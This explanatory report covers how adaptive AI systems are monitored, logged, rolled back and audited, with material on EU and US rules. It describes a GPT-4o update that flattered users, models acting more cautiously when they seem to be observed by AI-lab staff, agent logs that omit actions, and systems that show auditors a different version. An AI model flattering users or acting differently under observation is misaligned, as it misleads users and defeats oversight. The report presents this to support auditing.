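The most reliable way to learn what would happen without a warning is to hide the software's output for a random sample of cases, but a hospital could not ethically withhold a warning it believes is useful. It could instead run a new version alongside the old one, without showing doctors the new version's output, before putting it into use. It could also record every treatment that followed a warning, although estimating what would have happened otherwise requires assumptions that are hard to test. Diagnostic software is easier to check, because treatment does not change whether the patient had the disease on the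 day of the scan. But doctors may order a confirming test only for patients the software flags, so the cases it misses stay hidden.

### Choosing a response

The right response to an alarm depends on its cause. Rollback, which returns the live system to an earlier version, works for a fault introduced by an update. It does little about drift, because the earlier version would face the same changed patients or customers and might handle them even worse. In that case the operator may have to suspend the system, restrict it to cases it still handles well, or have people check its outputs until a retrained version passes its release test. Restoring old weights also won't remove a fault in what an agent has stored in memory.

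Suspending a system can also harm people who depend on it. A hospital that turns off a patient alarm that is becoming less accurate needs enough nurses to watch the patients instead. Operators should therefore decide in advance who may stop the system and what will replace it. They should also reassess the system before restarting it, because a hurried repair is an update too and could introduce a new fault.

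### The GPT-4o rollback

OpenAI's withdrawal of a sycophantic GPT-4o update in April 2025 is an unusually well-documented example. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

The update combined several changes, including ones meant to make better use of memory, newer data and user feedback. Each had looked beneficial on its own. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes that the user ratings probably made the problem worse, because people sometimes prefer agreeable answers.

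The update passed OpenAI's usual checks. Its scores on test questions generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, although its staff had discussed the risk. Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI went with the favourable numbers and released the update. It later called this the wrong decision.

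The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. OpenAI then watched early use and internal signals, including user feedback, and by Sunday it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model in every conversation, to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable. The episode lasted about five days. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

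Changing the harness first was sensible because it was faster than replacing the weights and limited the damage in the meantime. OpenAI could also return to a version it already knew, which would be much harder for a system that had learned separately from each user.

The case also shows the danger of training and testing a system on similar signals. User approval helped shape the update and then counted as evidence in its favour. A monitor that measured risk by the share of thumbs-down ratings could have reported an improvement as the model became more flattering. The measure that triggers an alarm should be as independent as possible of the reward used in training. OpenAI has since said it will add sycophancy tests to its release process and treat behavioural problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when user trials look good.

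Outsiders might have noticed a slower, related change six months before the rollback. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (Dai, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) analysed 137,154 posts from a Reddit forum about ChatGPT. Posts about using it for mental health support, or about becoming emotionally attached to it, began to rise soon after GPT-4o came out in May 2024. The paper's monitoring method, applied to the old posts in the order they appeared, detected the rise by October 2024.

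Reddit users are not representative of ChatGPT's users, and a post about emotional attachment does not prove harm. But the method needs no access to the company's data, so a regulator or university could use it on any widely discussed product. The timing also shows a limit of rollback, since returning to the previous GPT-4o could remove the faults of the April update but not a trend that had begun soon after the model's first release.

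### Duties to monitor and report in the EU

Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to have a monitoring system, in proportion to the risks, that actively collects and analyses performance data throughout the product's life. Where relevant, it must cover interactions with other AI systems, which could help with monitoring chains of products like the four in CERRE's hospital example. If a provider has reason to think its system breaks the Act's requirements, Article 20 requires it to correct, withdraw, disable or recall the system immediately, as appropriate, and to tell its distributors and, where applicable, the deployers.

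Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires providers to report serious incidents to national authorities. These include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of fundamental rights law. The law firm Jones Walker notes that the deadlines range from two to 15 days, depending on the severity and type of incident. The European Commission published draft guidance and a report template in September 2025 to help providers prepare.

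A statistical alarm is not in itself a serious incident. If a recruitment tool's error rate doubles, the provider may have to act under Article 20, but it must file an incident report only if the errors lead to one of the listed harms. The Act also sets no tolerance, window or maximum delay for monitoring. A provider could choose a running average that takes 25,000 cases to react and still argue that it monitors the system.

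Under Article 73, a provider must also inform the authorities before it investigates in any way that alters the system and could affect a later evaluation of the causes. If a system updates itself every few hours, its own updates or a quick rollback could destroy evidence of those causes. The safest course is to save a copy of the faulty version, stop the learning and then restore the earlier version.

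The start date for these duties is less clear. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the 2026 amendment postponed sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III, which contain Article 20 and the rules on which systems are high-risk. Articles 72 and 73 are in a later chapter, so they may formally have applied since August 2026. In practice they can have little effect before December 2027, when the first of the high-risk rules begin to apply.

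The Act has separate incident duties for the most powerful general-purpose models, and events have already tested them. In July 2026, after hacking incidents that involved OpenAI and Anthropic models, senior Commission officials said that developers should have tools to monitor their systems for security risks (Asharq Al-Awsat, *EU Says Necessary to Monitor High Risk AI Systems*, 2026). *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be. By late November, the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents (Uuk, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, 2026).

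### The review of FDA powers

US device makers must already report adverse events to the FDA. But someone first has to notice an injury and connect it to the device, which is difficult when software misses a disease that a doctor might also have missed. Errors could rise gradually for a long time without anyone filing a report.

In September 2025 the FDA asked for public comment, due in December, on how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026), Congress used the FDA's funding legislation for 2026 to give the agency 90 days to review its powers and report any legal changes it would need to oversee performance and patient safety after release. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, had recommended in a 2024 report that the FDA identify such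 changes.

The groups that the Congressional Research Service describes disagree on whether the FDA needs new powers. Some consider the existing device rules a poor fit for AI, while others believe they are flexible enough. The funding became law in November 2025, which made the report due in February 2026. The Congressional Research Service's briefing, published in June 2026, mentions neither a completed report nor any new monitoring requirement.

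## Keeping version records and tracing a harm to a change

Monitoring can show that a system's results have got worse, but an investigator also needs records to find out whether an update caused a particular harm. A version record shows which version was running, when, and what changed from the version before. An investigator who has a version record and a log of individual decisions can rerun a harmful case on the version that handled it and on earlier versions.

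### What to store

Suppose an online shop uses an AI agent to decide refund requests, and the agent wrongly refuses one. To reconstruct that decision, an investigator would need all of the following.

| Record | Refund example | Problem if it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Version identifier and time | Agent version 4.2, 3 March, 10:02 | Nobody knows which version to test |
| Weights, or a digest of weights stored elsewhere | The language model's weights | Nobody can confirm that a copy is the model that ran |
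| Harness | Instructions, tools and connecting code | A changed instruction can look like a change in the model |
| Settings | Degree of randomness, maximum refund | A rerun may differ for no visible reason |
| Input and memory | The customer's message and the agent's notes on earlier claims | The rerun tests a different case |
| Retrieved data | The refund policy as it read that day | A later policy may make a correct decision look wrong |
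| Tool responses | The delivery date from the order database | A wrong date can look like a fault in the model |
| Output and action | The refusal, and whether the agent sent it | Nobody knows whether the decision took effect |
| Reason and test result for the last update | "Reduce fraud"; passed on 2,000 stored cases | Nobody knows whether the maker checked for wrongful refusals |

A digest is a short string computed from a file, and even a tiny change to the file produces a different one. A common type is 64 characters long however large the model is, so logging one with every decision takes almost no storage. An investigator can use it to confirm that a stored copy is the model that ran, but nobody can rebuild the weights from it, so someone has to keep those too.

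*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* recommends logging an agent's reasoning, including plans it rejected and how retrieved information influenced it. These logs can suggest what to test, although a model's written reasoning may omit what determined its decision. According to *AuditWeave* (2026), current AI audit tools are particularly weak at linking an output to the specific inputs behind it. The appliedAI Institute's *Record-Keeping* suggests giving every dataset and training run its own identifier so that a fault can be traced back to training.

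### What a hash-chained log proves

Records are poor evidence if a company can secretly rewrite them after an accident. A hash-chained log makes rewriting detectable. In the version that Shaw (2026), in *No Decision Without a Record*, describes, the system writes an entry, joins it to the digest of the previous entry, and computes a new digest from the two together:

*h*ᵢ = SHA-256(*h*ᵢ₋₁ ‖ *e*ᵢ)

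Here *e*ᵢ is the new entry, *h*ᵢ₋₁ is the previous digest, ‖ means joining end to end, and SHA-256 is a standard way to compute digests. An inspector checks the log by recomputing every digest from the first entry onwards. If someone has changed entry 40, the recomputed digests stop matching the stored ones there.

Someone who controls the whole log could change entry 40 and then recompute all the later digests. An outside party can guard against this by holding a copy of a recent digest, which would not match the rewritten log. If the copy still matches, nobody has altered, removed or reordered the entries up to that digest since the copy was made, but the entries could still be false and the system may not have recorded everything.

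Shaw tested software that decides whether an agent's actions may go ahead, to see if its log would lose entries. The software saves each decision to the log before it answers the agent. Over 70 runs with 155,946 requests, Shaw crashed, froze or disconnected parts of the system, and every decision that the software returned was in the log. Shaw then let the database confirm entries before saving them to disk. In five runs, crashes erased seven decisions that the software had already returned, yet every log still passed its check, because a chain of entries remains valid when only the newest ones are lost.

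An entry also does not prove that an action took place. In the main tests, 4,548 decisions arrived after the agent's software had stopped waiting for them.

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) recommends comparing an agent's log with a second record that the agent does not write. In one of the paper's examples, an agent's signed log lists three emails, but the company's mail gateway shows four from the same account. The log passes its check, and only the comparison reveals the unexplained fourth email. The paper also cites an experiment with 28 planted omissions and false entries. A hash chain over the log kept by the agent's own harness detected none, while a log kept outside the harness detected all 28.

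### Why a record of changes may not reproduce the behaviour

A good log can show when a company changed its system and what test the change passed, but reproducing the system's behaviour is harder. Akhtyamov makes this distinction about the simulated compliance check, whose release gate logged the digests of the harness before and after each edit. All 43,814 log entries passed verification. But if a lender ran the same harness on a vendor's hosted model, the vendor could change the model without the change appearing in the lender's log. The system's behaviour might also change because a tool returned newer data or someone edited a document that the agent looks up.

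Hosted models sometimes change unexpectedly. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) cites infrastructure bugs at Anthropic in 2025 that made Claude's answers worse. The bugs went undetected for weeks, although at their peak they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.

Many vendors offer pinned versions, which let a customer stay on one dated model until the vendor retires it. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends pinning where possible and running fixed test cases that reveal changes in a model's characteristic behaviour. But Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues point out in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) that customers have no practical way to verify that a pinned model has stayed the same.

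Comparing two answers to the same prompt is not enough to show that a model has changed, because an unchanged model's answers also vary. Besides the random choice of words, the underlying probabilities shift slightly depending on which other requests the vendor processes at the same time and which chips it uses.

The 2025 paper deals with this by comparing average probabilities from two dates. Its method repeatedly sends a model the letter "x" and records the probabilities of the model's possible first tokens. It then shuffles the results between the dates many times to see how often chance produces an equally large difference. At GPT-4.1's prices, hourly checks would cost about $0.14 a year, compared with $146 and $332 for two other methods. Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 hosted endpoints (models as offered by particular vendors) for more than four months and found nine likely changes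 among one vendor's 14 endpoints.

Only 23% of the endpoints that Chauvin and colleagues could reach on OpenRouter, a large gateway to hosted models, provide token probabilities. Their 2026 method needs only the model's output. It finds prompts for which two tokens are almost tied as the model's first choice, so even a small change to the model can alter which one it picks.

An operator who runs one of these tests every day has evidence about whether the model they can rerun is still the one that handled the case. The tests do not show what changed or whether the change was harmful.

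### Replaying the harmful case

With good records, an investigator can test whether an update caused a harm. In the refund example, the investigator first reruns the request on the version that handled it, using the same memory, retrieved documents and tool responses, to confirm that it refuses again. The investigator then runs the same request on the previous version. If each version always gives the same answer to the same input, one run of each is enough. The update caused the refusal if the new version refuses and the old one approves.

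If the same request can produce different outputs, the investigator has to run it many times on each version. If the new version refuses the request in 80 of 100 runs and the old version in 4 of 100, that is strong evidence that the update caused the refusal. If the figures were 55 and 45, the old version might well have refused the customer too.

An update can change several things at once. If the shop replaced the model and rewrote the instructions on the same day, the investigator can also run the old model with the new instructions and the new model with the old ones. Testing combinations matters because changes can interact, as OpenAI believes they did in the sycophantic GPT-4o update.

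Agents are harder to replay. The old version may send a tool a request that the new version never sent, so the log will contain no response to it. The investigator has to simulate the missing response, which weakens the evidence.

### Estimating the share of harm due to an update

An investigator can also compare the rates of harm in a group of cases. Suppose the shop's agent wrongly refused 2% of valid refund requests before an update and 5% afterwards. For every 1,000 valid requests, that means 20 refusals under the old version and 50 under the new one. The 30 extra refusals make up 60% of the 50:

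attributable share = (5% − 2%) / 5% = 60%

This calculation assumes that nothing else changed. If customers also began sending more complicated requests that week, those requests might explain part of the increase. Running the same stored requests through both versions removes this problem. The precision of the estimate also depends on the amount of data. If the two rates came from separate samples of 1,000 valid requests, the 95% confidence interval for the attributable share would run from about 33% to 76%.

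The 60% figure does not show whether the update caused any particular refusal. The old version would have refused some of the requests anyway, and the two rates cannot identify which ones. Courts can respond to this uncertainty with disclosure orders and presumptions, but replaying the individual case gives better evidence when the records allow it.

The calculation can also understate the update's effect. Suppose the update corrected 10 of the 20 old refusals and introduced 40 new ones. The total would still be 50, but the update would have caused 80% of them. The shop could discover this by replaying all 50 requests on the old version.

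How much of a harm is traced to updates also depends on which earlier version is used for comparison. If ten updates each raised the refusal rate by 0.3 percentage points, taking it from 2% to 5%, the last update would account for only 6% of current refusals. The ten updates together would account for 60%. An investigator should therefore test the baseline version as well as the previous one.

If a system learns continuously and nobody saves snapshots, this comparison is impossible, because the version from before the harm no longer exists and the version that caused it may be gone too. The shop would still see refusals rise from 2% to 5%, but it could not tell how much of the rise came from learning and how much from a change in its customers. Retraining an old version from stored data would help only partly, because small differences in hardware and the order of calculations can produce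 different weights. Daily snapshots would let an investigator find the day the behaviour changed, but not the conversation that changed it.

### Logging duties under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act will require some of these records from December 2027 at the earliest. Under the official text on the European Commission's *Article 12* page, high-risk systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help identify risks and substantial modifications, and support monitoring by providers and deployers.

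Article 12 lists specific log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must include the times of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result. The article does not expressly require a recruitment tool's log to include a version identifier, although a log without one would be little help in identifying a substantial modification. Technical standards may add detail, but according to Zhao, an international standard on AI logging and a European one were still awaiting final approval in September 2026.

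Even a detailed technical log can leave out human errors. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that many failures come from how people delegate work to a system and oversee it. If a manager approved the shop's refusals without reading them, a replay could reveal the faulty update but not the manager's part in the harm.

Providers must keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose and lasts at least six months, according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*. The European Commission's *Article 26* page gives the same minimum for deployers. Other laws, especially data protection laws, can change the period.

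Six months is often too short for tracing harm. Fibresolve's patients typically waited seven months for a final diagnosis, and by then a hospital that kept logs for only the minimum period could have deleted them. A hospital would struggle to argue that six months suited such a product, but the Act lets providers and deployers make the initial judgement. Article 18 requires providers to keep technical documentation for ten years after a system goes on the market. A year after an injury, a patient's lawyer might therefore be able to learn how a version worked in general but not what it did in that patient's case.

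The duty to keep logs also covers only logs the company controls. The vendor of a hosted model may hold logs that neither the provider nor the deployer can obtain. Flux Point Studios, a software company, warns that a system can outlast the contract with the supplier that keeps its logs. A customer can reduce this risk by requiring access to the logs and a copy of them when the contract ends.

### Update opacity

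A maker's version records do not help users who never learn what changed. *Update Opacity* (Ferrario and Hatherley, 2026) examines cases where users cannot understand why a new version gives a different output for the same input. This can happen because the maker kept no usable record, because users cannot get the record in time, or because the record is too technical for them.

The paper's main example is software that recommends whether to treat a stroke patient locally, transfer the patient to a specialist centre, or monitor and reassess. After a firmware upgrade to the hospitals' scanners, the provider retrains the model. Overall accuracy improves slightly and the update stays within the limits of the conformity assessment, but the software's advice on transfers changes for some elderly patients. Four days later, a doctor who does not know about the change decides to monitor a patient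 who needed a transfer, and the patient deteriorates. The provider can show that its system complied with the rules, and the hospital can show that it trained its staff, but neither can show that the doctor knew about the change.

Telling users about every update would overload them, so Ferrario and Hatherley propose a threshold. The provider scores the system on several measures, such as accuracy and robustness. Let *m*(*t*₀) be the scores at release and *m*(*t*ᵢ) the scores after a later update. The provider informs users if

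Δ(*m*(*t*₀), *m*(*t*ᵢ)) > *ε*,

where Δ measures the distance between the two sets of scores and *ε* is a threshold chosen for the product. In the stroke example, the software would display a short notice that its advice on transfers may have changed for patients over 75, with a link to more detail. Auditors would get a fuller record, and the hospital would confirm that it had received the notice.

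This would give investigators evidence of who knew about a change, but how well the rule works depends heavily on the choice of measures. The rule would detect the change for elderly patients only if the provider scored that group separately or used another measure that reflected the change.

Comparing every update only with the original release can also miss a change that matters to users. Suppose the software recommended transfers for 30% of elderly patients at release and 45% after an update, and doctors got used to the higher rate. If another update returned the rate to 30%, the rule would require no notice, because the scores would match those at release. The rule would catch this change if it also compared each update with the version users were last notified about.

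### Limiting the costs

Saving every version of a model in full can take a lot of storage. A model with 27 billion weights occupies about 54 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, so saving 12 versions a day would take about 237 terabytes a year. If updates use low-rank adaptation, the maker can store the base model once and save only the added layers for each version. The maker could also delete most old versions after a set period but keep the baseline, regular snapshots and any version involved in a complaint.

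Logging can also slow a system down. In Shaw's tests on one laptop, saving the log entry took about 45% of the server's time per decision when demand was low. The software could sustain about 58 decisions a second for one customer. That is enough for a shop's refunds, but Cursor's Tab handles more than 4,600 requests a second on average. A product with that much traffic would need to save entries in batches or use many separate chains.

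Decision logs may contain medical histories, CVs or private messages. Zhao recommends that the second record include only the fields needed to check a claim, with limits on access and retention. But a replay requires the full input, so a company that stores too little cannot trace a harm. One compromise is to keep full records until the deadline for complaints or lawsuits has passed, then only the version identifier and a digest.

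Deleting personal data from a hash-chained log would break the chain. To avoid this, a company can store the data separately and put only its digest in the log. It should add a random value to the data before computing the digest. Otherwise, someone could recover a short item, such as a date of birth, by trying every possibility until the digest matched. The company can later delete the data and the random value without breaking the chain.

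Weights, instructions and training data may also be trade secrets, but a company can give their digests to an outside party without revealing the contents. If an auditor or court later needs the files, the company can disclose them in confidence, and the digests will show whether they are the originals. An independent custodian could also hold encrypted copies, in case the company loses its own or goes out of business.

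## Inspection by regulators and outside auditors

An outside auditor of an adaptive system can examine how one version behaves, how the vendor produces new versions, or both. Suppose a vendor's recruitment tool has reached version 4.2. To audit that version, the auditor runs it on test applicants and reports its error rate, overall and for each group. To audit the process, the auditor picks some past updates and checks whether the vendor tested each one properly, who approved it, and what happened to the updates that failed.

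A version audit gives direct evidence about one version of the software, which the vendor may replace the next week. A process audit gives some evidence about future versions too, but it is weaker evidence about any one of them. An auditor who only confirmed that OpenAI had followed its process would have found nothing wrong with the sycophantic GPT-4o update. A better auditor would have asked why OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy. Findings about a process also go out of date, for instance when the company changes its release test.

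An auditor with access to stored versions of the system can combine the two approaches by retesting a random sample. If the vendor recorded an error rate of 6% for a version and the auditor finds 11%, the version probably makes more errors than the vendor recorded, and the vendor's testing may be unreliable.

### How long a finding about one version lasts

A finding about one version does not become worthless as soon as the maker releases another. Let *e*(*A*) be the error rate of the audited version and *e*(*N*) the error rate of the new one on the same kind of cases. Let *d* be the share of cases on which the two versions give different answers. The versions can differ in correctness only on those cases, so

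*e*(*A*) − *d* ≤ *e*(*N*) ≤ *e*(*A*) + *d*.

Suppose the audit put the error rate at no more than 9%, after allowing for sampling error, and the regulator's limit is 12%. If the new version disagrees with the audited one on less than 3% of cases, it is still within the limit. The auditor can estimate the disagreement rate by running both versions on the same cases, without waiting for ground-truth labels.

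As in release testing, the auditor should compare each new version with the audited one, not just with its predecessor, and calculate the disagreement rate separately for each important group. If a group makes up 10% of cases, an overall rate of 3% could mean that the answers changed for 30% of that group.

The calculation has other limits. It assumes the mix of cases stays the same, so drift can invalidate the finding even if nobody changes the software. It treats corrections and new mistakes alike, so an update that fixed 5% of the answers would also use up the allowance. It also works better for systems that give a definite answer, such as "shortlist" or "reject", than for chatbots, which can word the same answer in many ways.

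A system that changes during the audit causes a different problem. Suppose an auditor sends the system 1,000 test cases over two weeks, and an update arrives halfway through. The old version gets 4% of its 500 cases wrong and the new one gets 16% wrong. The auditor would report an error rate of 10%, which describes neither version and makes the one still in use look better than it is. Labelling each answer with a version identifier would reveal the jump. But at Composer's fastest pace of one release every five hours, two weeks could include 67 versions, which leaves about 15 cases for each. The auditor would do better to test a frozen copy and measure how much the live system differs from it.

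### When to audit again

A regulator can order a new audit on a fixed date, after a certain number or size of updates, after an alarm, or at random.

| Trigger | Example | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar | Every three months | Predictable cost | The maker can hold back a risky update until the auditor leaves |
| Number of updates | Every 50 releases | Keeps pace with a fast-changing product | The maker can bundle many changes into one release |
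| Size of change | When 3% of answers differ from the audited version's | Depends on the effect of the updates | Needs both versions and realistic test cases |
| Alarm | When the measured error rate passes a limit | Directs effort to likely faults | Harm may already have occurred |
| Random | A 2% chance for each release | The maker cannot prepare for it | Can easily miss a single bad version |

Audits on a fixed schedule are the easiest to organise. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, describes a new certification for AI agents that includes quarterly retesting. A product that released a version every five hours would go through more than 400 versions between tests.

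Random audits don't have to delay any of those releases, because an auditor can test stored versions afterwards. Suppose 20 of 400 releases broke a rule. An auditor who retests 60 at random has about a 96% chance of picking at least one of the 20. If only one release broke the rule, the chance falls to 15%. Random audits are therefore likely to expose a developer that is often careless, but they will probably miss a rare accident, even if it did a lot of damage.

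For a fast-changing product, the best starting point seems to be to trigger re-inspection based on the size of the change, because this trigger is the most closely tied to whether the earlier inspection's finding still holds. It will miss drift, so the regulator also needs an alarm, and some random audits would discourage the maker from manipulating the trigger or the alarm. The EU AI Act's rule on substantial modification is already a trigger of this type, but it sets no numerical threshold.

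### The stage a rule governs and the stage of the check

A regulator can check compliance with a rule at the stage the rule governs or later, but not earlier. *Regulating Algorithms* (Gillis, Nelson and Spiess, 2025) calls the stage a rule governs "rule timing" and the stage at which the regulator checks it "scrutiny timing". The paper divides an algorithm's life into the periods before training, between training and release, and after release. This table applies the framework to a lender that uses a model to approve loans.

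| Rule for the lender | Stage the rule governs | Earliest check | Possible later check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not train on applicants' ethnicity | Before training | When the lender applies for a licence | After rejected applicants complain |
| The trained model must pass a stress test | Between training and release | Before release | After release, on a stored copy |
| Approval rates must not differ too much between groups | After release | After release | None |

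Gillis and colleagues see particular promise in rules about the trained model. Rules about inputs are rigid, because the regulator has to write them before anyone knows what the model will look like. Rules about outcomes can penalise lenders for bad luck. For example, a regulator might penalise any lender whose default rate exceeds 5%. A careful lender's model would produce 4% in a normal economy, but a recession pushes the rate to 7%. A careless lender's model would normally produce 6%, but a boom brings it down to 4%. The rule then penalises only the careful lender. Testing both models on the same past applicants would show which lender had been careless, and the regulator could do this before either made a loan, whereas nobody can test a human loan officer's judgement as thoroughly in advance.

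The argument for such rules is that examining a complex model and its training data may take far more work than counting defaults. Gillis and colleagues suggest that a regulator could wait to examine the model until outcomes go wrong, an approach they call conditional scrutiny.

The framework has one training phase followed by one deployment phase. An adaptive system returns to the stage between the two with every update, so a regulator that required a check before release would have to repeat it each time. Conditional scrutiny is therefore more attractive for adaptive systems than for locked ones. But the regulator can inspect the version that made the bad loans only if the lender kept a copy.

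### Practical obstacles after release

Auditors may disagree about what counts as a failure. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) discusses COMPAS, a tool that US courts have used to predict whether defendants will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica found that it wrongly flagged Black defendants more often. The developer replied that its risk scores meant the same thing for every group.

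A tool's flags can be equally accurate in two groups even though it wrongly flags a larger share of one group. Suppose 500 of 1,000 people in group A will reoffend, and 200 of 1,000 in group B. A tool flags 500 people in A, of whom 300 reoffend, and 200 in B, of whom 120 reoffend. A flag is right 60% of the time in both groups. But the tool wrongly flags 200 of the 500 people in A who do not reoffend, or 40%, compared with 80 of 800 in B, or 10%. For an adaptive system, the regulator should choose the measure before the first audit and keep it for later versions. Otherwise a maker whose model got worse on one measure could switch to another.

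Live data are also messier than a test set. An auditor who wants to judge a system only on reasonable uses may first have to decide which uses count as reasonable. When there are too many to sort by hand, software has to do it, which introduces errors. Teachers and programmers use the same language model very differently, so its average results can shift just because the mix of users changed.

When an auditor finds a fault in a live system, the maker has to correct it quickly and may not have time to retrain the whole model. The auditor will not have examined the repair. Vadlamani and colleagues argue that auditing should become continuous, with statistical estimates of the risk that a system is breaking a stated limit. Their proposal is more a research agenda than a finished method, and it works only where someone has defined the limit. They point out that safety is much less well defined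 than fairness, for which US regulators already have numerical rules of thumb.

### What access an auditor needs

Company staff can usually see everything. Regulators get partial or full access, and independent auditors get partial access. Outside researchers and users can only send queries and look at the answers.

A researcher can query a recruitment tool with pairs of CVs that are identical except for the applicant's name and count how often the tool treats them differently. But queries alone can't establish why the tool does this, whether the vendor knew, or how many updates failed their tests. For that, the auditor needs test results, incident reports and version records. An auditor who also has the weights and harness can run thousands of cases on a separate computer, where the vendor can't watch or interfere.

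Documents may not be enough either. In an interview for Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited around 30 AI companies, said that auditors mainly need access to people, and that an auditor with a million documents gets no further than one with none. Chiodo also thinks an audit team needs an expert for every role in the development team, which would make audits expensive and good auditors scarce.

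### Passing with one version and serving another

A company could show the auditor a more careful version of its AI system than the one customers use, by recognising the auditor's account and sending its requests to a special copy. Volkswagen did something similar with diesel cars whose software reduced emissions during official tests. The versions could also differ by accident, if an update reached customers while the auditor was still examining the old version.

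A digest proves that the auditor's copy matches the one in the company's records, but not that customers are getting that copy. To check what customers are getting, the auditor can rerun a random sample of live decisions on the audited version with the same inputs. If the live system differs on 1% of cases, a sample of 300 has about a 95% chance of including at least one mismatch. This method works for systems that always give the same answer to the same input. For hosted language models, the auditor would need repeated queries and statistical tests like those Chauvin and colleagues developed.

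A dishonest company could also supply false logs, so the auditor should send some test cases through ordinary customer accounts. If the product adapts to each user, the auditor has to sample many users' copies.

Even an honest company's model may respond differently to auditors. Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, reported in August 2026 that leading models change their behaviour depending on who the user appears to be. According to Krywko, the researchers varied only the user's apparent identity. The effects were small on average, but the models gave more cautious answers to apparent employees of AI labs. Older models sometimes wrote in their reasoning that they recognised the user. Newer ones no longer do, which makes the problem harder to spot. Chiodo therefore wants auditors to sample a model's behaviour when it does not detect that it is being observed. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce,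 objects that random samples of real conversations do not help anticipate new problems.

### Banks and standing supervision

In banking, inspection continues after approval. Supervisors examine a bank for as long as it operates, and they expect it to keep checking the models it uses to set prices, approve loans and measure risk.

On 17 April 2026, US regulators replaced their main guidance on model risk, SR 11-7 (2011), with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2. The Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency issued the new guidance together and rescinded the old, according to the FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026).

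The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* describes a cycle that could suit adaptive systems. Banks keep an inventory of their models and generally validate each one before its first use. They then compare its outputs with what happened, and consider recalibrating or rebuilding it if performance moves too far from expectations. The guidance calls for "effective challenge" by experts who are independent enough to be objective and influential enough to get a model changed. It sets no schedule for repeating a validation. The timing depends partly on how often and how much the model changes, so each bank in effect decides when to revalidate.

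The guidance also recommends that banks validate models supplied by vendors and monitor their results, even if the vendor withholds its code and data. If a bank customises a vendor's model, the guidance recommends that it document and evaluate the changes.

The guidance contains no enforceable standards. The agencies promise not to criticise a bank merely for departing from it, although they can still act against unsafe practices or breaches of law. They expect it to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

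The guidance also leaves out generative and agentic AI, on the grounds that these are "novel and rapidly evolving". It covers a conventional machine-learning model that retrains every month, but not a language-model agent that assesses borrowers. The agencies say only that a bank's own risk management should determine the controls for such systems. The guidance therefore omits the systems most likely to change between inspections, though the agencies' reluctance to write rules that would soon be obsolete is understandable. As Akhtyamov notes, the EU AI Act treats assessing people's creditworthiness as high-risk. A lending agent could therefore need a formal conformity assessment in Europe while falling outside the American guidance.

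### Automated supervision in the UK

Human inspectors would struggle to keep up with thousands of financial firms whose AI agents change every week. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) asked Sheldon Mills, one of its executive directors, to study how AI could change retail finance. *The Mills Review*, which the FCA published in July 2026, calls an "Agentic Supervisory Model" a necessity. The model would give the regulator AI tools to monitor the market and detect risks that spread across many firms. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) lists building it among the review's recommendations, along with adapting the rules where necessary as firms adopt more autonomous systems.

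Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) argue in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* that when AI acts without human approval, supervisors cannot manage risk effectively by looking back at what went wrong, and that regulation has to become more active. They also point out that a bank may not know about risks its suppliers created, so inspecting the bank alone may not reveal them. Microsoft, which sells AI to regulated firms, funded their research.

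Automated supervision could make continuous auditing affordable, since software can check every firm every day. But the supervisor's tools would change too. If the FCA updated its detector and alarms doubled overnight, it would have to work out whether the firms had got worse or the detector had become more sensitive. It would need version records and release tests for its own software, and probably an outside inspector to check them.

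### The auditors promised under the White House accord

No US regulator supervises the developers of the most powerful general-purpose models the way bank supervisors oversee banks, but six companies have promised to hire outside auditors. SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's name for AI) on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the two-page agreement is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements, and that President Trump described it as morally binding.

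In December the companies each agreed to form an internal safety team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. They also committed to minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, and will aim to have an independent board committee review compliance by the same date. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

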